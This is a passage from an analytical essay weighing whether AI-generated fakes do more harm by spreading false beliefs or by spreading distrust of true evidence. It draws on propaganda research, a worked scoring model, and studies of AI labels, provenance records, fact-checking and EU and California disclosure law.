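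Cynicism is better documented inside Russia, but it often exists alongside belief. Maxim Alyukov's *Making Sense of the News in an Authoritarian Regime* (2022) draws on focus groups with Russian television viewers about the conflict in Ukraine. Many were critical of state television and took little interest in politics, but still repeated parts of the official account. People can say that all media lie and still get much of what they believe from the channel they hear most.

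A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Imagine a viewer who gives every report the same very small weight, a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and who hears the government's claim 20 times and the opposing claim twice. If the viewer treats each report as separate evidence, the government's reports multiply the odds in its favour by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, while the opposing reports divide them by only 1.21. A viewer who began undecided would end up about 85% confident in the official claim, despite distrusting every source equally. The mistake is to count 20 repetitions as 20 independent reports. Avoiding it requires checking where each report came from, and cynics have often lost the interest in news to do that.

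This is a serious problem for ranking distrust against false belief, because distrust of all sources can help cause false belief.

China's government has relied more on distraction. For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, not Engaged Argument* (2017), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied leaked emails from the propaganda office of one Chinese district. They extrapolated from that district to estimate that people working for the government write about 448 million social media posts a year while posing as ordinary citizens. Most of the leaked posts praised the country or its revolutionary heroes, and few argued with critics. The posts appeared in bursts, often when there was a risk of protest. They made up only about one in 178 posts on commercial platforms, so their timing probably mattered more than their number. The study shows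 what the government was trying to do, but it does not measure whether the posts made readers lose interest in protest.

Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that distraction and small inconveniences work mainly on people with little interest in politics, while determined readers get around them. The same might be true of AI-generated clutter. Most people don't search very hard, so clutter could keep them from a true report by making it slightly harder to find, even if it convinces no one that the report is false.

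The clearest evidence of political withdrawal in China suggests a cause other than doubt. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Haifeng Huang found that Chinese students with more exposure to state propaganda were no more satisfied with the government than others, but were more likely to think it was strong enough to keep control and less willing to take part in dissent. They were apparently responding to the government's power rather than to uncertainty about the facts. Withdrawal in China is therefore weak evidence about what AI would do in a democracy, because a flood of AI fakes from thousands of unconnected people doesn't demonstrate a government's power, and a reader in Germany does not risk prison by acting on a true report.

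Disengagement may also be reversible. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone had little effect, because few students used it to read foreign news. Some also received temporary rewards for visiting foreign news sites. These students kept reading after the rewards ended, learned more about politics and became more critical of the government. Their earlier lack of interest was partly a habit, and a few months of encouragement changed it. Censorship is a different obstacle from doubt, so the experiment doesn't show that the same approach would work on people who have given up because they can't tell what is real.

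## Which costs more, rejecting truths or accepting falsehoods?

A person who believes nothing avoids every falsehood but misses every truth. William James raised this choice between avoiding error and finding truth in 1896, and Ball and colleagues think their simulated communities faced the same choice. Ranking the harms of AI also requires measuring lost truths and acquired falsehoods on a single scale.

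Acerbi, Altay and Mercier built a simple model of this kind in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*. Simulated people come across news items. They gain a point for each reliable item they accept and lose a point for each piece of misinformation they accept, while rejected items count for nothing. If $m$ is the share of items that are misinformation, $r$ the acceptance rate of reliable news and $f$ that of misinformation, the average score per item is

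$$S = (1-m)\,r - m f.$$

They set $m$ at 5%, $r$ at 60% and $f$ at 30%, which gives a baseline score of 0.95 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.555. The value of $m$ is a rounded figure from studies of unreliable websites before generative AI.

Out of 1,000 items, people in this model accept 15 falsehoods and reject 380 truths, or about 25 rejected truths for every accepted falsehood. A small change in how people treat reliable news can therefore matter more than a large change in how they treat misinformation. The figures don't show that AI does more harm through distrust, because people were rejecting true headlines long before deepfakes.

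### What a point of trust is worth

If everybody stopped believing misinformation, the score would rise by $mf$, or 0.015. A rise of $\Delta$ in the acceptance of reliable news adds $(1-m)\Delta$. The two gains are equal when

$$\Delta = \frac{mf}{1-m} = \frac{0.015}{0.95} \approx 0.016.$$

Ending all belief in misinformation is therefore worth the same as raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to about 61.6%.

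The paper puts the break-even at about one point instead of 1.6, probably because of how the simulation assigns acceptance rates. Each person's rate is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, restricted to values between 0 and 100%. When the curve is centred on zero, only its upper half remains, so people who are meant to reject all misinformation accept about 8% of it on average. Adjusting for this lowers the break-even to about 1.2 points. The same adjustment fits the paper's other results. If people start out accepting 90% of misinformation, the formula gives 4.7 points, the adjusted formula gives 4.2, and the paper reports 4. If misinformation makes up 10% of news, the formula gives 3.3 points, the adjusted formula gives 2.4, and the paper finds that 3 points are more than enough.

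The gap hardly affects the main conclusion, but one of the paper's claims is slightly too strong. Under the exact formula, a one-point rise helps more than ending all belief in misinformation only when misinformation is below about 3.2% of news, which is lower than the paper's limit of 5%.

Generalized distrust lowers the acceptance rates of both reliable news and misinformation. If each rate falls by 5 points, people lose 0.0475 from rejecting reliable news more often and gain 0.0025 from rejecting misinformation more often, so the score falls by 0.045. Doubling misinformation to 10% of news, with acceptance rates unchanged, lowers the score by the same amount, from 0.555 to 0.51.

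This tie depends on the assumption that the total amount of news is fixed, so extra misinformation displaces reliable news. Displacement accounts for two thirds of the harm from doubling misinformation. If people read the extra falsehoods on top of their usual news, they would accept 15 more falsehoods for every 1,000 items they used to read. The 5-point fall in trust would still do harm equivalent to 45 items, three times as much.

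Five points is a plausible size for a short-lived effect. The warning video that Tulin and colleagues tested may have lowered acceptance by nearly 4 points, which would mean a loss of 0.036 if it lasted. But Hoes and colleagues found that the effects of their warnings had disappeared within a week.

Suspicion can also be selective, in which case it may not harm true beliefs. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested this on groups of language models that debated a question and then voted. When every model in a group had read a false passage, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. When the passage was true, or there was no passage, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically clear. Even if human readers responded in the same way, the warning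 might not improve their accuracy overall. When 95% of items are true, losing one point on true items cancels a gain of 18 points on false ones, so a study has to be very precise to show that a warning is worth giving.

### How the ranking depends on the share of falsehoods

The table keeps the acceptance rates at 60% and 30% and changes only how common misinformation is.

| Misinformation as a share of items | Rise in acceptance of reliable news worth as much as ending all belief in misinformation | Cost of a 5-point fall in acceptance of everything |
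|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.049 |
| 5% | 1.6 points | 0.045 |
| 10% | 3.3 points | 0.040 |
| 25% | 10 points | 0.025 |
| 50% | 30 points | 0 |

If half of all items were false, general suspicion would do no net harm, and if more than half were false, it would help. Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed content is fake is not evidence that anyone belongs in the last row, because it appears to cover all synthetic content rather than false claims. But someone who gets health advice mainly from TikTok could be close to the 25% row, and a reader of a good newspaper is probably near the top of the table. Different people, or the same person on different apps, may therefore need opposite advice.

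The acceptance rates matter less. In *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information* (2022), Acerbi, Altay and Mercier took these rates from experiments with hand-picked and sometimes old headlines. In one study that avoided this problem, an algorithm selected popular new stories from low-quality sources, and people rated them within three days of publication. They accepted 57% of true news and 37% of fake news, which raises the break-even only to 1.9 points. In another study, people accepted 65% of reliable news from prominent websites such as the New York Times but 48% from less prominent ones such as Politico. That gap is about ten times the break-even, so helping people recognize good outlets they barely know may do a lot of good.

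The share of misinformation could also change as people respond to it. In *Second extension of the model* (2022), the same researchers assumed that each accepted item makes its own kind more common, as might happen if people shared it or an algorithm promoted it. Reliable news took over completely when an accepted falsehood affected the mix as much as an accepted truth did, and also when it had ten times the effect. Misinformation took over in most runs when an accepted falsehood had 100 times the effect, a ratio they consider highly unrealistic.

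The tipping point is lower than 100. At the start, people accept 570 truths and 15 falsehoods per 1,000 items, so misinformation's share begins to grow once each accepted falsehood has more than 38 times the effect of an accepted truth. If misinformation started at 25%, the threshold would be 6 times, a ratio that is easier to imagine on a platform that promotes whatever keeps people watching. Still, this version of the model always ends with news that is entirely true or entirely false, so it is a poor guide to where a real platform would settle.

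The basic score does not reflect disengagement because it is an average per item, so a person who gives up half their news keeps the same score. If the score counted totals, reading 10% less would lower it by about 55 points for every 1,000 items the person used to read, more than the 45 points lost from the fall in trust. The model therefore leaves out part of the harm that the distrust thesis describes.

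It also treats every item as separate, which probably makes distrust look worse than it is. Suppose that each story, true or false, reaches people in five reports, that they judge each report independently, and that accepting one is enough to convince them. Then 99% believe a true story and 83% a false one. If people become 5 percentage points less likely to accept each report, these figures fall to 98% and 76%. The score drops by only 0.004, about a tenth of the earlier drop. In practice, someone who distrusts one newspaper's report of a story will often distrust the next, so the real drop is probably between the two.

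### How much worse is a falsehood than a missed truth?

So far, believing a fake cancer cure has counted for no more than missing a football result. To allow for greater harm, give each accepted falsehood a weight $w$:

$$S = (1-m)\,r - w\,m f.$$

The ranking is quite sensitive to this weight. With $w = 2$, doubling misinformation causes a loss of 0.06 and the 5-point fall in trust causes a loss of 0.0425, so they are no longer tied. With $w = 10$, doubling misinformation causes eight times as much loss as the fall in trust. At $w = 19$, the fall in trust causes no net loss, because there are 19 reliable items for each false one and the benefit of rejecting falsehoods equals the harm of rejecting truths. Above that, a community would be better off trusting everything less.

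The weight is a ratio of averages. Most reliable news has little practical value to any one reader, so a few disastrous falsehoods could raise the ratio to 20.

Acerbi and colleagues reply that for each piece of misinformation, there could be a piece of reliable information that counters it, so accepting the correction does as much good as accepting the falsehood does harm. On this view, if falsehoods deserve heavy weights, some truths do too. They also cite evidence that much misinformation has minimal effects, even when it looks dangerous.

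The argument about corrections works when doubt and false belief lead to the same action. For example, a person who rejects a genuine flood warning stays at home, and so does a person who believes a false rumour that the danger has passed. *Optimal Verification of (Mis)Information in Networks* (2022) studies a planner whose goal suits this case. The planner wants as many people as possible to be correctly informed and gives no extra weight to errors. The paper shows that, under some conditions, more checking reduces the spread of true information as well as false.

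It works much less well for fraud. If the employee in Hong Kong had doubted that the people in the video meeting were real colleagues, the money would probably not have been sent, so the loss came only from believing they were. A truthful warning that the meeting was fake would have been extremely valuable to that employee but almost worthless to everyone else.

Counting the correction as a separate benefit also implies that a deadly lie can leave society better off. Suppose a false cure does 1,000 units of harm to each person who believes it, and the model counts 1,000 units of benefit for each person who accepts the correction. At the usual acceptance rates, the lie does an average of 300 units of harm per person exposed and the correction adds 600 units of benefit, for a net gain of 300. In reality, the correction mostly repairs damage. If everyone saw it in time and 60% of believers accepted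 it, it would prevent 180 of the 300 units of harm. If only one believer in five saw it, it would prevent 36.

Most misinformation may have little effect, but the exceptions could still account for most of the total effect. In *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a natural experiment with American cable television. A channel's position in the line-up varies more or less randomly from place to place and affects how many people watch it. Researchers used this variation to show that exposure to unreliable news sources reduced social distancing early in the Covid pandemic. The model also counts misinformation by source, so it would give readers a point for accepting the Chicago Tribune's misleading headline about a doctor's death.

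Averages also hide differences between people. Suppose misinformation makes up 3% of the news that 95% of people see, and 43% of what the other 5% see. The overall average is still 5%. For the majority, ending belief in misinformation would raise the score by less than one extra point of trust in reliable news would. For the minority, it would raise the score by as much as almost 23 extra points of trust. A 5-point fall in acceptance of all news would lower the majority's score by 0.047 and the minority's by only 0.007. Tay and colleagues add that vulnerable people may receive misinformation tailored to their psychological weaknesses. Misinformation can also harm people who believed nothing false, such as the victims of a riot. An average score is an especially poor guide when a single error could cause a catastrophe.

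Gordon Pennycook, a Cornell University psychologist who studies misinformation, thinks too much trust is more dangerous than too little. He and the columnist agreed on this in *Political deepfakes will hijack your brain*, an early 2024 column in The Star, though they also thought too little trust could make people doubt real things. The columnist thought people should aim for discernment. Part of Pennycook's concern was that people share posts without considering whether they are true.

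Pennycook's own research helps show where he and Acerbi and colleagues disagree. His meta-analysis with David Rand, which Acerbi and colleagues call their most reliable source on acceptance rates, found that people accepted 61% of true headlines and 25% of fake ones. If 5% of news is misinformation, these rates imply about 30 rejected truths for each accepted falsehood. Someone who thinks credulity is worse must therefore believe that more than 5% of news is false, that each accepted falsehood does much more harm than a rejected truth, or that AI will increase credulity more than doubt. Sharing gives some reason to think accepted falsehoods do more harm, since one person who believes a false story can pass it to hundreds of others, while other people will usually pass on a true story that one person doubts. But Pennycook was giving a judgement in an interview, not reporting a calculation.

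### Does each harm cause the other?

The calculations so far treat doubt and false belief as separate quantities. Altay and Mercier (2026) argue in *Misinformation is a symptom* that the two share deeper causes. They think widespread mistrust and polarization make misinformation appealing and also cause much of the behaviour blamed on it. On their account, misinformation shapes specific false beliefs, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, but does not necessarily cause people to refuse vaccines. If they are right, distrust is the more basic problem, though it is a political distrust that AI did not create.

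They were responding to *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2024), which argues that misinformation is fairly common under reasonably inclusive definitions and affects important beliefs and behaviour. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) replied in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that the influence runs both ways. *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation* had already compared the situation to a fire, which needs both oxygen and a lit match. Low trust in science may make a person receptive to a false claim about vaccines, but without the claim they would have been less misinformed.

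Experiments show that false beliefs can lead to distrust and that the reverse can also happen. Merva, Šrol and Čavojová (2025), in *Institutional Distrust*, describe an experiment in which people who watched a video claiming that the moon landing was a hoax trusted the government less, both immediately and two weeks later. *Validity testing of the conspiratorial thinking and anti-expert sentiment scales* cites evidence that exposure to a conspiracy claim can lower trust even in government institutions unrelated to the claim. In the other direction, Merva and colleagues cite an experiment by Einstein and Glick, who found that people could become more prone to conspiracy beliefs in circumstances such as political scandals.

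To find out which direction is stronger in ordinary life, Merva and colleagues analysed a panel of more than 900 Slovak adults surveyed three times between October 2021 and spring 2023. Belief in Covid conspiracy theories predicted later distrust of experts more strongly than distrust predicted later belief. For trust in the government, distrust was the stronger predictor between the first two surveys, and belief was the stronger predictor between the last two.

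Their method could not separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs* (Adamus, Šrol and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same panel and a method that could. People's usual trust in institutions and their usual level of conspiracy belief had a correlation of −0.79, so much of the apparent influence may simply reflect that the same people were distrustful and conspiracy-minded throughout. But people whose trust was unusually low for them in the first survey tended to have stronger conspiracy beliefs in the second. Between the second and third surveys, stronger conspiracy beliefs came before lower trust instead. This is weak support for a vicious circle, from one country during a pandemic.

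Other attitudes may also drive false belief. *People who support authoritarianism tend to endorse election conspiracy beliefs* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another study that followed people over time. The study linked support for authoritarianism to stronger belief in election conspiracies but found no evidence that those beliefs fostered antidemocratic views. This finding fits Altay and Mercier's position better than their critics', at least for this kind of belief.

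Doubt can also turn into false belief when people try to resolve it. The column in The Star mentions research in which people became more likely to believe made-up stories after looking them up on Google. The columnist attributes this to many people searching for confirmation, which is easy to find online. Some propagandists want to cause both harms at once. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misinformation as strategy* that people increasingly use misinformation to create uncertainty and distrust as well as to persuade.

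A count of lost truths can be misleading if falsehoods cause distrust. In *First extension of the model* (2022), Acerbi, Altay and Mercier assumed that accepting misinformation makes people less willing to accept reliable news, while accepting reliable news makes them slightly less willing to accept misinformation. In the most extreme version, with the damage from a falsehood 100 times as strong as the protection from a truth, the score fell by about 20 points on a scale where the baseline is 55.5. Most of the loss came from reliable news that people now rejected.

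They found that, even then, raising acceptance of reliable news by one point did more good than ending all belief in misinformation. But they made this comparison after misinformation had already lowered acceptance of reliable news by 20 points. If people had never accepted any misinformation, their acceptance of reliable news would have stayed at 60% under the model's rules. Making up for the damage afterwards would take a rise of about 21 points in that acceptance. Someone who looked only at which beliefs people had lost would blame nearly all of the damage on distrust, although misinformation had caused it.

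## Which defences reduce deception without spreading doubt?

A fair test of a defence includes both true and false items. If all the items were false, a lesson that led people to reject everything would get a perfect score. A good defence lowers belief in the false items and maintains or raises belief in the true ones. Researchers have tested AI labels and fact-checks this way fairly often, and provenance systems much less often.

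### Labels on AI content

An AI label identifies the origin of a text or picture, not its accuracy. In an early test, Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, asked 4,976 people in the United States and Britain to rate true and false news headlines, some of which ChatGPT had written. In the first of their two experiments, the label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, and it also occurred when the researchers put the label on human-written ones. A label reading "False" lowered ratings of false headlines by 9.3 points and had no clear effect on the true headlines shown with them.

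Like general suspicion, such a label does more good than harm only when more than half of the items it covers are false, assuming that believing a false item is as bad as doubting a true one. The penalty also arose because people wrongly assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label had no clear effect.

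Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a better sample of 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It did not change support for the policy or concern about misinformation in online news generally. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, roughly 0.08 points instead of 0.24, so it may shrink as the technology becomes familiar. The study tested only one label on one article, which makes it weak evidence about people who see dozens of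 labels a day.

People may not notice labels on pictures. In the British newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues, 46% of people who saw an unlabelled AI image later said it was AI-made, and a label raised this only to 52%. Of those who saw the genuine news photograph without a credit, 47% said it was AI-made. The question allowed only yes or no, so many of these people were probably guessing.

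Interest in the newsletter was linked more closely to whether people thought the picture was AI-generated than to whether it was. Among people who identified their picture correctly, those shown the AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter than those shown the real photograph. Among people who misidentified their picture, those shown the AI image were more likely to want it, by a similar amount. In both comparisons, the people who thought they had seen an AI picture were less interested. The researchers couldn't randomize that belief, and readers who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to call its photograph fake. If the belief does reduce interest, an honest outlet can lose readers over a genuine picture.

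*The Debrief* describes a study with the opposite result, in which AI labels made false claims seem more credible, possibly because some people see computers as objective. In both cases, people used the label to judge whether a claim was true, which it isn't designed to show.

### What happens to the posts without labels?

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, measured the effect of labels on labelled and unlabelled posts together. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts, six of each of four kinds. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels with some mistakes. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

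| Post | Effect of labels on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | lower |
| True claim, AI image | lower |
| False claim, human-made image | higher |
| True claim, human-made image | no clear change |

As intended, the labels reduced belief in false claims shown with AI images, but only slightly, from about 18% of people to about 15%. Across all the posts, discernment fell slightly, from a $d'$ of 0.47 to 0.41, while response bias did not change. So the labels shifted suspicion without increasing it overall. People became more suspicious of AI images and less suspicious of old or misleading photographs, which are still a common way to deceive people.

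The loss of belief in true claims may matter less for now, because few real posts seem to pair AI images with true captions. The researchers found too few of these posts, so they had to write the true captions themselves. News organizations also rarely illustrate stories with realistic AI images, though that could change.

Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled headlines, so it may be specific to pictures. However, earlier research found a similar effect with warnings about disputed claims. When only some posts carry a warning, people find the others more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which this happened even after participants were told how the labelling worked.

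On real platforms, a missing label is weak evidence that a post is authentic. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues covered 400 posts, including 43 deepfakes, of which platforms had labelled only 14. The other 386 posts therefore still included 29 deepfakes, so a missing label should lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that a post is a deepfake only from 11% to about 7.5%.

The auditors also uploaded 17 realistic files from ten AI tools to find out why labels were missing. Fifteen files carried machine-readable signs of their origin, but platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X labelled 7 of 17. Better software could fix much of this gap, but it would help less when people remove the signs on purpose, so the fakes that stay unlabelled will tend to include the most deliberate ones.

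A harm label, which marks a post as potentially misleading, avoids some of these problems. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Wittenberg and colleagues found that origin labels and harm labels both reduced belief in misleading posts, but harm labels were better at discouraging people from sharing them. However, somebody has to judge whether a post is misleading, while software can add an origin label automatically.

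### Proving that a recording is genuine

A provenance system lets honest people show where their material came from, instead of relying on deceivers to admit what they made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Its records, which the public sees as "Content Credentials", work as follows:

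1. When someone takes a picture, a supporting camera calculates a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the image data. It puts the hash in a record called a manifest, with details such as the time and the device, and signs the manifest with a secret digital key.
2. When someone edits the picture, supporting software writes a new manifest that lists the changes and refers back to the old one. It calculates a new hash and signs the result with its own key.
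3. When someone views the picture, a checking program recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks the signature against a certificate, which identifies the signer, and then displays the history.

If somebody swaps a face in ordinary software and leaves the old manifest attached, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. But *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a passed check cannot reveal events nobody recorded in the manifest, or establish that the scene itself is true. For example, a camera could sign a genuine photograph of a fake image displayed on a good screen. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the standard excludes part of each file from the hash, so someone could alter that part unnoticed, and that some of the system's advocates have overstated what it proves.

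The record is also easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file as things that can remove it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, most of the original signals were gone, though OpenAI's and Google's tools could still detect the invisible watermarks that some files contained. A watermark is a pattern in the picture itself, so it survives copying better than an attached record. It holds less information, but a checking program could use it to find a full record stored elsewhere.

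These losses matter because viewers could come to treat a missing record as a sign of fakery. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) forecasts that people will grow more sceptical of material without provenance as they see more material with it, which would be rational. Suppose a bystander's clip is 80% likely to be genuine before viewers check for a camera record, and fakes never carry a valid one. If 10% of genuine clips like it reach viewers with their records intact, a missing record lowers that probability only to 78%. If 90% do, it falls to 29%. A newspaper can keep its records intact by buying cameras that sign their images and hosting its own pictures, but a witness with an old phone and a messaging app can't. Viewers should therefore compare the witness's clip with others from similar phones and apps, but they may not.

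The closest evidence on real viewers suggests that they may pay little attention to provenance. Adena and colleagues added a news agency's credit to the genuine photograph in their experiment, and the share of people who thought it was AI-made fell only from 47% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. A printed credit is much weaker proof than a signed record, but it is also easier to understand. If people also ignore signed records, signing will have little effect on how much they trust either signed or unsigned pictures. Journalists, courts and human rights investigators, who have time to check a record, would get most of the benefit.

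### Helping people recognize good reporting

Most media lessons teach people to spot bad information. In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust in traditional media* (2024), Altay, De Angelis and Hoes tested whether teaching people to recognize reliable news also helps. In their experiment with 3,919 Americans, some read tips for spotting false news, others read tips for recognizing reliable news, and others read a mixture. All three improved discernment. The sceptical tips mainly lowered belief in false news, while the mixture both lowered belief in false news and raised belief in true news. The tips on reliable news mainly raised belief in true news, and they also raised trust in traditional media. The mixture worked best when three quarters of the news was true, the most realistic of the proportions they tried. By the scoring that Acerbi and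 colleagues proposed, even a small lasting rise in belief in true news would be valuable, but people rated the headlines soon after reading the tips, so the study doesn't show that the rise lasts.

Journalists can also explain how they reported a story, with mixed results. *The Story Behind the Story* (2022), by Masullo, Curry and colleagues, found that readers thought better of a news outlet when a box beside an article explained why and how journalists had covered the subject. But in Sweden, *You Ain't Seen Nothing Yet* (2014), by Karlsson, Clerwall and Nord, found that adding features such as links and explanations of how journalists had framed a story had almost no effect on credibility. Openness may do more when readers have a particular reason to worry. Altay and Gilardi describe an experiment by Toff and Simon in which readers trusted articles less if a label said AI had generated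 them, but listing the articles' sources removed much of that penalty.

Trust in an outlet is not enough to measure success, because an unreliable website can also add an impressive box about its methods. A better experiment would put the same kind of box on good and bad reporting and test whether readers can tell the difference. A list of sources should do better on this test than a general promise to be careful, because readers can check the list, while a dishonest publisher can easily make the same promise.

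### Fact-checks by experts, crowds and machines

Fact-checking is one of the few defences that reduce deception and also protect true evidence from liars who call it fake. Because a fact-check concerns a particular claim, it gives readers little reason to doubt anything else. Fact-checks improved discernment among the Americans in Hoes and colleagues' experiment, and in Schiff and colleagues' experiment, one appeared to cancel the liar's dividend. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* (Bueno, 2024) recommends more attention to fact-checking, along with labels for synthetic content and media literacy.

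However, Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) describes two experiments with nearly 7,000 people in which successful corrections often wore off. Corrections may also fail to repair a reputation. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made people less likely to think a deepfake was real but did not undo their worse opinion of the politician, though much of that bad feeling had faded by the end of the week.

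Professional fact-checkers are also few and slow. On X, volunteers write Community Notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans misleading and accurate posts. People on both the left and the right trusted the notes more than simple warning flags, mainly because the notes explained what was wrong. The notes also helped them identify misleading posts.

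The main weakness of community notes is that they often appear too late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues found in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) that reposts fell by almost half once a note was attached. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because most sharing had happened before the note appeared. Because notes also require agreement, many disputed posts go without one, and readers could wrongly take the absence of a note as approval.

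AI systems can fact-check claims immediately, but their mistakes can make people doubt true claims and believe false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was unsure. That version of ChatGPT dates from 2023, and newer systems can search the web and make fewer such errors. But a system that is accurate on average can still fail during breaking news, as Grok did when it labelled the genuine video of Netanyahu a deepfake. *The Debrief*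 reports that X users often treat Grok's fact-checks as authoritative.

An AI fact-checker should be tested as rigorously on true claims as on false ones. Suppose it checks 950 true claims and 50 false ones, catches 90% of the false ones, and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. It will reject 45 false claims and about 48 true ones, so slightly more than half of its "false" verdicts will be wrong. That share would be smaller if it checked only claims people already suspect, because more of those are false.

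### What the law requires in late 2026

Laws in the European Union and California deal mostly with where content came from, not whether it is true. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of generative AI must put machine-readable marks in their output, and organizations that use AI must visibly disclose deepfakes. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), people must also be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and organizations must label AI text on matters of public interest. The Act exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

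A July 2026 EU amendment gave some providers more time. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists the marking deadlines, which differ for systems already on the market. California's duties come from its AI Transparency Act of 2024 and a 2025 amendment, AB 853. The table gives the California dates the legislature set in 2025.

| Duty begins | European Union | California |
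|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers mark the output of new AI systems. Organizations disclose deepfakes and some AI text. | Large AI providers put hidden marks in images, video and audio, let users add visible ones, and offer a free detection tool. |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers mark the output of systems that were on the market before August. | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Large platforms show users standard provenance data and may not knowingly remove it. |
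| 1 January 2028 | | Makers of new cameras and phones offer an option to record provenance. |

In the EU, fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that a company can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that it complies, since the Commission and the AI Board have judged the Code adequate.

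These laws leave large gaps. The EU's disclosure rule exempts people who make deepfakes for purely personal, non-professional purposes, an exemption that Rijsbosch and colleagues think could cover many social media users. Someone who wants to deceive can also use a tool whose maker ignores the law. The EU's Digital Services Act expects the largest platforms to reduce serious risks and lists prominent deepfake labels as one way to do so, but doesn't strictly require them. California's 2027 rule deals more directly with the loss of records on upload, and its 2028 rule is one of the few that help people prove something is real.

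### What to pay for first

Suppose a funder must choose between two programmes, and 5% of the items people see are false. The first makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept a false item and 1 point less likely to accept a true one. For every 1,000 items, it prevents 5 false beliefs and 9.5 true ones. The second makes people 1 point more likely to accept a true item and doesn't change how often they accept false ones, so it adds 9.5 true beliefs per 1,000 items.

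A funder who thinks a false belief is no worse than a missed truth should reject the first programme even if it is free. Its benefits and harms balance if a false belief is 1.9 times as bad as a missed truth, and it beats the second programme if a false belief is more than 3.8 times as bad. For an audience that sees 25% false items, it wins once a false belief is 0.6 times as bad. The funder's choice therefore depends on whom the programme reaches as well as on which harm seems worse.

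A regulator who thinks false belief is the main harm would focus on areas where deception is common or especially harmful. Banks could confirm large transfers through a second channel, platforms could act faster against fake doctors, and developers could be required to test whether their chatbots will promote falsehoods on request. This regulator would want as many fakes as possible labelled, and would accept that people might reject some true claims as a result.

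If distrust is the main harm, general warnings about deepfakes and labels that readers mistake for verdicts are a poor use of money. The money would do more good funding reliable local news, tips on recognizing it, and experts who can quickly confirm genuine footage for small newsrooms and human rights groups. Fact-checkers would spend more time confirming true stories that people doubt. Rules like those in court, which require some evidence before anyone can challenge a recording as fake, would also be a higher priority.

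Several measures are worth funding whether the main harm is distrust or false belief. Fact-checks that explain their reasons reduce belief in specific falsehoods and can protect true stories from false denials. Making AI assistants more accurate, and more likely to state when evidence is missing, would reduce both invented facts and false claims that real content is fake. Platforms could preserve provenance records through uploads and tell viewers that a missing record proves nothing. Teaching people to recognize manipulation can help them tell true claims from false ones, though researchers still disagree about how well existing educational games do this. Regulators could require platforms to publish how each new label or warning affects belief in both true and false posts, which would cost little and show which measures to drop.

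## What changes in models of catastrophic risk?

Few people think that doubt alone could kill millions. Researchers who study catastrophes usually treat damage to public knowledge as a risk factor, which makes some other disaster more likely or harder to handle. The disaster could be a pandemic, a war or an accident with a powerful AI system. Write $h$ for the chance that a dangerous event begins and $q$ for the chance that society then fails to contain it. The chance of catastrophe is

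$$R = h \times q.$$

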